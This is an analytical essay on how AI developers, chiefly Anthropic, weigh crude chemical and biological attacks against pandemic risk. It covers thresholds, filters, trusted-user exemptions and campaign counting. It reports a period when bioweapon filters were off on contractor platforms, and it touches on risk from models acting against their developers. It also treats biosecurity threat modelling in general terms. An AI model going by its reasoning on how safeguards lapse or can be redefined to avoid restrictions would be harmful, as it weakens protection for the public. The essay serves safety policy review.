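Two assessors who agree on every estimate of harm, frequency and uplift can still disagree about whether a model poses a catastrophic risk if they count crude attacks by different rules. The table lists five possible rules and applies each to the crude class in the earlier worked example, where AI adds 0.05 successful crude attacks and about one expected death a year, compared with about 200 expected deaths from pandemic attacks.

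| Rule | What triggers safeguards or a report | Result for the crude class in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave crude attacks out | Only attacks that could start a pandemic | Never counts |
| Count any attack above a low casualty line | A material risk of one attack with more than fifty victims | Counts, if one such attack every 200 years is "material" |
| Use separate tiers | A separate capability threshold for each class of attack | Can trigger the crude tier, but not the pandemic tier |
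| Count by added expected harm | Total added deaths a year above a limit | Adds about 0.5% to the pandemic total |
| Count a campaign together | Total harm from linked attacks in a set period | Takes more than fifty years to pass fifty deaths, even if every attack counts as linked |

Anthropic comes closest to leaving crude attacks out, at least when it decides what to test first, and it has explained this choice in some detail.

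### Anthropic's priority for pandemic agents

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* starts with individuals or groups of modest means who attempt mass murder. They could kill many more people with a known chemical or biological weapon, and Anthropic thinks a capable enough model could raise novices to the level of experts. That description fits crude attackers well, but within this category Anthropic gives priority "for the time being" to biological threats with pandemic potential.

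Anthropic prioritizes pandemics for two reasons. A pandemic would do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even if few people attempt to cause one. Anthropic also believes that AI could supply the knowledge and skill that attackers now lack, in which case the model would bear a real share of the responsibility. Many people in the field share this priority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all the AI experts it asked about their biggest fear named a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop.

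A developer can give crude attacks a low priority without ignoring them. Anthropic describes the range of topics its models refuse as "quite broad", and its usage policy forbids help with chemical and biological weapons in general. Anthropic also notes that its September threat intelligence report covers biological misuse and conventional weapons, so the company looks for some harms well below its catastrophic thresholds.

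The priority affects what Anthropic measures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes three automated tests for known biological weapons, all of which concern viruses. A model could become much more helpful to someone planning an attack with a bacterium or a toxin without any change in its scores on these tests.

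Anthropic also asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third scored it zero. Since there are so few experts and they disagree so widely about the scenarios Anthropic considers most important, there is a reasonable case for not also spending their time on less harmful ones.

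### Does the argument about chemical attacks apply to anthrax?

Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones partly because it thinks an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale. That would give the authorities chances to detect the attacks before the harm added up. The same argument might apply to biological agents that, like chemical weapons, don't spread from person to person, though the February report doesn't extend it to them.

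The claim that a catastrophe would take repeated attacks fits crude attacks better than it fits the agents used in them. Most crude biological attacks have hurt few people or none, so a crude attacker would probably need many attacks to cause a catastrophe. But in published models of a large anthrax release, a single competent attack kills 100,000 people or more. An assessor who leaves anthrax out because crude attackers do little harm with it assumes that AI won't make those attackers more competent, which is what the assessment is meant to find out.

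The claim about detection is weaker for biological agents. Many chemical weapons injure people within minutes or hours, near the site of the attack, but infections take longer to appear and can look natural. In the Oregon and Tokyo cases, the authorities took a year or more to learn what had happened. Detecting an attack also doesn't guarantee catching the attacker quickly. Whoever sent the 2001 anthrax letters posted the second set three weeks after the first, and the FBI took years to settle on a suspect.

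How much protection repetition gives depends on the chance of stopping the attacker each time. If that chance is d after every attack, then:

probability of completing n attacks = (1 − d)^(n − 1)

Suppose an attacker needs ten attacks to harm more than fifty people. If the police have a 30% chance of stopping the attacker after each attack, the attacker has about a 4% chance of reaching the tenth. If the police have a 5% chance, the attacker's chance is about 63%. Nobody has a good estimate of the police's chance of stopping someone who uses crude biological attacks, but the Oregon and Tokyo cases suggest that it may be low until somebody realises there has been an attack.

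The formula also assumes a single attacker. If ten strangers each carry out one attack, arresting the first doesn't stop the other nine. If all ten exploited the same weakness in the safeguards, the developer could fix it, but only if investigators discovered that an AI model had helped.

Anthropic's argument also depends on its high harm threshold. If a catastrophe means destabilising global systems, there should be plenty of warning before small attacks add up to one. Under California's SB 53, a single attack that seriously injures 51 people is enough, and there may be no earlier attack to detect. The reasoning therefore should not be copied into Anthropic's separate compliance documents.

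The argument justifies ranking non-contagious agents below contagious ones, particularly because doctors can treat the people exposed and the outbreak won't keep growing, but it doesn't justify leaving non-contagious agents out.

Anthropic bases its safeguards partly on the expectation that a non-expert would need dozens of exchanges with a model over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is complex. It therefore worries most about ways around its filters that keep working throughout a long project. The filters are meant to block brief requests too, but Anthropic says it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations gave significant help. An assessor should test separately whether crude attacks would also need that many exchanges, since they may be less complex.

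### Critics of the pandemic focus

In a TIME article earlier the same month, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) objected to the field's focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank.

Hersman and Nelson think the focus on individual attackers leads people to neglect states and terrorist groups. They also argue that a test about pandemic viruses is a poor guide to how much a model can help with chemical weapons, improvised explosives or non-contagious biological agents, because the technical work is different. Each kind of weapon therefore needs its own test.

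Only the argument about weapons supports giving more weight to crude attacks. States and well-organised groups are the most capable of sophisticated attacks, so a company that followed the advice about attackers might pay even less attention to people with little skill or money.

Hersman and Nelson also warn that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one. If so, crude attempts would matter as warnings of something worse, apart from the harm they do. The article gives no example of an attacker who progressed this way. Aum Shinrikyo used biological weapons before chemical ones.

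In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a newsletter article responding to Hersman and Nelson, Al Mauroni doubts that a disturbed loner with little education could cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, even with an AI model that had no safeguards. He accepts that such a model could help with some laboratory work, but thinks serious obstacles would remain and the attacker would sooner buy a gun. In his view, governments should worry more about a natural pandemic, which is much more likely and could affect millions.

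If Mauroni is right, his argument counts against Anthropic's priority at least as much as against Hersman and Nelson's, because a loner who can't manage a crude attack is even less likely to start a pandemic. He is also writing about mass casualties, while the state laws require only 51 deaths or serious injuries, a threshold the Oregon commune came close to without any AI. His argument is about how governments should spend their money, but a developer that already runs filters for pandemic agents might extend them to other agents at much less cost.

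### What the companies' current ratings mean

In February, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It published its next Risk Report on 14 August and corrected the earlier rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The correction was prompted by a gap in safeguards, not by new evidence about attacks. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic left the vetting to outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker, the less skilled of the two types in Anthropic's weapons thresholds. The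 gap was therefore especially relevant to crude attacks.

Anthropic later searched the conversations with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but The Next Web reports that discovering it made the company think other unknown failures were more likely.

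This correction is separate from the August report's change to its misalignment rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* covers that change, a rise in risk from "very low" to "low". The rating concerns models acting against their developers' intentions and has no bearing on crude biological attacks.

In September, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, because it is hard to tell whether a model passes that threshold. With safeguards in place, it put the catastrophic risk from known weapons at "low, but still not negligible". It found that the model did not reach CB-2, because the model produces few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Even so, Anthropic restricted what the public version will do in dual-use biology, research that could serve both medicine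 and weapons.

None of these ratings comes with a number. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. An assessor who thinks Anthropic has underestimated crude attacks therefore can't work out how many more would change the rating.

OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers much the same attackers as Anthropic's CB-1, but it may cover a wider range of weapons. It refers to known biological or chemical threats, while CB-1 requires a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. If a model helped novices make something that could injure a dozen people at most, OpenAI's wording, taken alone, would probably cover the case, while Anthropic's probably wouldn't. However, OpenAI's definition of severe harm suggests excluding it, unless many small attacks count together.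 A "High" rating and a CB-1 finding are therefore not interchangeable.

### What a low casualty line costs

A rule that counts any attack with more than fifty victims is the easiest to audit, and three states use it to decide what developers must disclose and report. It works less well as a trigger for safeguards, because less harmful attacks generally require less ability, so more models exceed a lower threshold.

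Human experts average 22% on a test of practical virology questions. Anthropic reports scores of about 40% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 58% for Mythos 5.1. A threshold set at the experts' level would put all three models in one category, although Anthropic considers the oldest, Sonnet 3.7, safe enough to run with its lighter protections. A company also has less reason to look closely at whether a model has crossed a threshold once the necessary safeguards are in place, and Anthropic says it may then spend less time discussing this.

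Legitimate biologists would bear most of the other burdens. Pandemic viruses are a specialised subject, but many non-contagious agents come up in ordinary work. Doctors, food inspectors and teachers all have reasons to ask about salmonella. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a model about food-borne bacteria and ten of them want to hurt someone. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else would stop nine attackers and block about 10,000 legitimate users, or roughly 1,100 for each attacker stopped. If only 10,000 people asked, including the same ten attackers, the filter would block about 11 legitimate users for each attacker stopped.

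Companies can exempt trusted users from their filters, but vetting those users takes work. In February, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's filters. Apart from US government users with security clearances, only a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic vetted these customers by hand. It now has a verification programme for life scientists, but no such programme could vet everyone who has a question about food poisoning.

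Anthropic says its cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless requests because it wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. That may be right for hacking, where the model has become much more dangerous. The case for a wide margin is weaker for crude biological attacks, because the expected harm is lower and so many people have innocent questions. A low casualty threshold therefore makes more sense as a trigger for reports than for filters.

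### Separate tiers and warning levels

A company can also give crude attacks their own threshold, with lighter safeguards than those for pandemic agents. Anthropic already varies its safeguards from model to model. In its trial of attack planning, people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the control group, well below the threshold of 2.8 times, so the company kept Sonnet 4 on its lighter safeguards. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests and giving users a way to report dangerous answers.

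A tier for crude attacks could require the lighter set of safeguards for every model, along with filters for unmistakable requests and a procedure for reporting threats to the police. Restrictions on legitimate research would apply only to the pandemic tier. The company would need separate tests for each tier, including tests on bacteria and toxins, and few such tests exist. But it could then respond to a growing risk from crude attacks without restricting legitimate work such as food inspection.

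The main weakness of tiers is that the company can redefine them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" attackers. Since May 2026, it has covered only a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but finds they don't meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz, reviewing an earlier model in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, says the new threshold is strictly harder to meet and objects to Anthropic calling the change a clarification.

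Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a model that seems dangerous as though it had crossed a threshold even if it hasn't. Anthropic's restrictions on dual-use biology in Fable 5.1 fit the second prediction. Both responses may be sensible, but outsiders can't predict them from the published tiers.

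One proposed remedy is to add intermediate warning levels. Companies would keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as firm limits, but also commit in advance to extra precautions when a model made a particular part of an attacker's work much easier. The triggers would be measurable, such as how much faster people finish a task with the model's help, or how often a human has to correct the model.

The case for warning levels is that an assessor needs evidence about nearly every step to show that a model has crossed a threshold for complete weapons development, while one missing step is enough to show that it hasn't. No company can ethically test the whole process, so "not crossed" will usually be easier to defend, even when everyone involved acts in good faith.

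Levels between CB-1 and CB-2 would mostly help with sophisticated attacks. For crude attacks, a company would need warning levels at or below CB-1. It could, for example, commit to a review if a model halved the time that beginners took to learn a harmless laboratory task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. A test that recorded only success or failure would have missed this difference. More levels would mean more definitions to argue about. A company could also weaken a warning level as easily as a threshold, unless it had to explain the change publicly.

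### Counting by expected harm

Anthropic argues from expected harm that pandemic agents should have priority, but its February report gives no figures for that harm. To support the claim that AI could make attacks more likely, Anthropic cites Righetti's model, which covers only epidemics and explicitly excludes anthrax. Neither source therefore compares pandemic agents with non-contagious ones. The ranking is probably right, but anyone who wants to know the size of the gap in expected harm will have to estimate it.

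If a company set a single limit on expected harm, crude attacks would almost never trigger it. With a limit of 100 added deaths a year, the crude class's expected harm in the worked example would have to rise about a hundredfold to reach the limit on its own, and the pandemic class would already have exceeded it. One solution is to give each class its own limit, which combines expected harm with separate tiers.

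Expected harm is more useful for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether a class of attack counts. Suppose one filter prevents 100 expected deaths a year and blocks 10,000 researchers, while another, aimed at crude attacks, prevents half a death and blocks 20. The first prevents far more deaths, but it blocks 100 researchers for each death prevented, compared with 40 for the second. A company that dismissed crude attacks because they made up only 0.5% of these expected deaths would miss the more efficient filter.

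The estimates needed for this take a lot of work to produce and are easy to bias. A developer could make the smaller filter look pointless by assuming that crude attackers would switch to guns, or make it look essential by assuming that one crude attack in a hundred would kill thousands. Publishing those assumptions with the result would let others check how much the result depends on them.

### Counting a campaign together

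Anthropic's argument about chemical weapons implies that small attacks can add up. If numerous chemical attacks could together "reach catastrophic levels", then numerous attacks with a non-contagious biological agent presumably could too. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would add the attacks together, or whether the same attacker would have to carry them all out.

A company could count only attacks by the same person or group together toward a threshold. It could also include attacks by unconnected people who used the same weakness in its safeguards, because fixing that weakness might prevent more of them.

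Whichever approach a company chooses, someone has to count the attacks. Police and hospitals may know about an attack without knowing that the attacker used AI, while a developer may see suspicious conversations without learning what happened next. Anthropic had monitored conversations after the fact to look for ways around its filters, but it said in February that it had given this work less priority because the results weren't useful enough. Its threat intelligence team still looks for misuse. A company that gives small attacks less weight because it expects the authorities to notice a series of them should be able to say who would notice and how the company would find out.

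A sensible campaign rule would set a number of attempts in a year that triggers a review before any new restrictions. Suppose people normally attempt an average of one crude attack a year, and the trigger is four in a calendar year. If attempts vary only by chance, following a Poisson distribution, about 2% of ordinary years would trigger a review. If AI tripled the average to three attempts a year, about 35% of years would.

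Lowering the trigger to three attempts would raise those figures to 8% and 58%, so the company would discover a real increase sooner but investigate more false alarms. A false alarm takes up some staff time, which is far less harmful than blocking thousands of biologists. Reviewers would also have to establish whether AI played any part in the attacks, since a war or a much-publicised attack could cause a similar cluster.

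### A checklist for reviewing a decision

A board member, regulator or outside evaluator can review a decision about crude attacks without repeating the whole assessment. Anthropic's oversight trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not.

For crude attacks, the most important thing to check is whether the company has given a reason for everything it left out. Anthropic's February report doesn't focus on radiological and nuclear weapons because the main obstacle to making them is access to materials, which a chatbot can't supply. This is a good example because a critic can test the reason against evidence. The published threat model contains no similar explanation for non-contagious biological agents.

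The table lists six checks and applies them to the February report's assessment of known weapons.

| Check | What a reviewer should find | Anthropic's February 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition stated | The scale of harm that each threshold refers to, and whether injuries count | Defines "catastrophic risk" in general terms, but gives no scale for CB-1 |
| Baseline dated | The tools an attacker would have without the model, and the date of each trial | Uses the public internet as the baseline; relies on a planning trial of Claude Opus 4 for the newer Opus 4.6 |
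| Attack classes separated | Separate estimates for crude attacks, non-contagious agents and pandemic agents | Separates known from novel weapons, but has no separate estimate for non-contagious biological agents |
| Tail assumptions shown | The largest attack considered, its probability, and whether the ranking changes without it | Cites the economic cost of COVID-19, but gives no probabilities |
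| Exclusions justified | A reason for each exclusion or low priority, and the evidence that would reverse it | Gives reasons for radiological, nuclear and chemical weapons, but none specific to non-contagious biological agents |
| Legal duties checked separately | The same attack scenarios assessed under each law that applies | Leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents, which a reviewer would also need to read |
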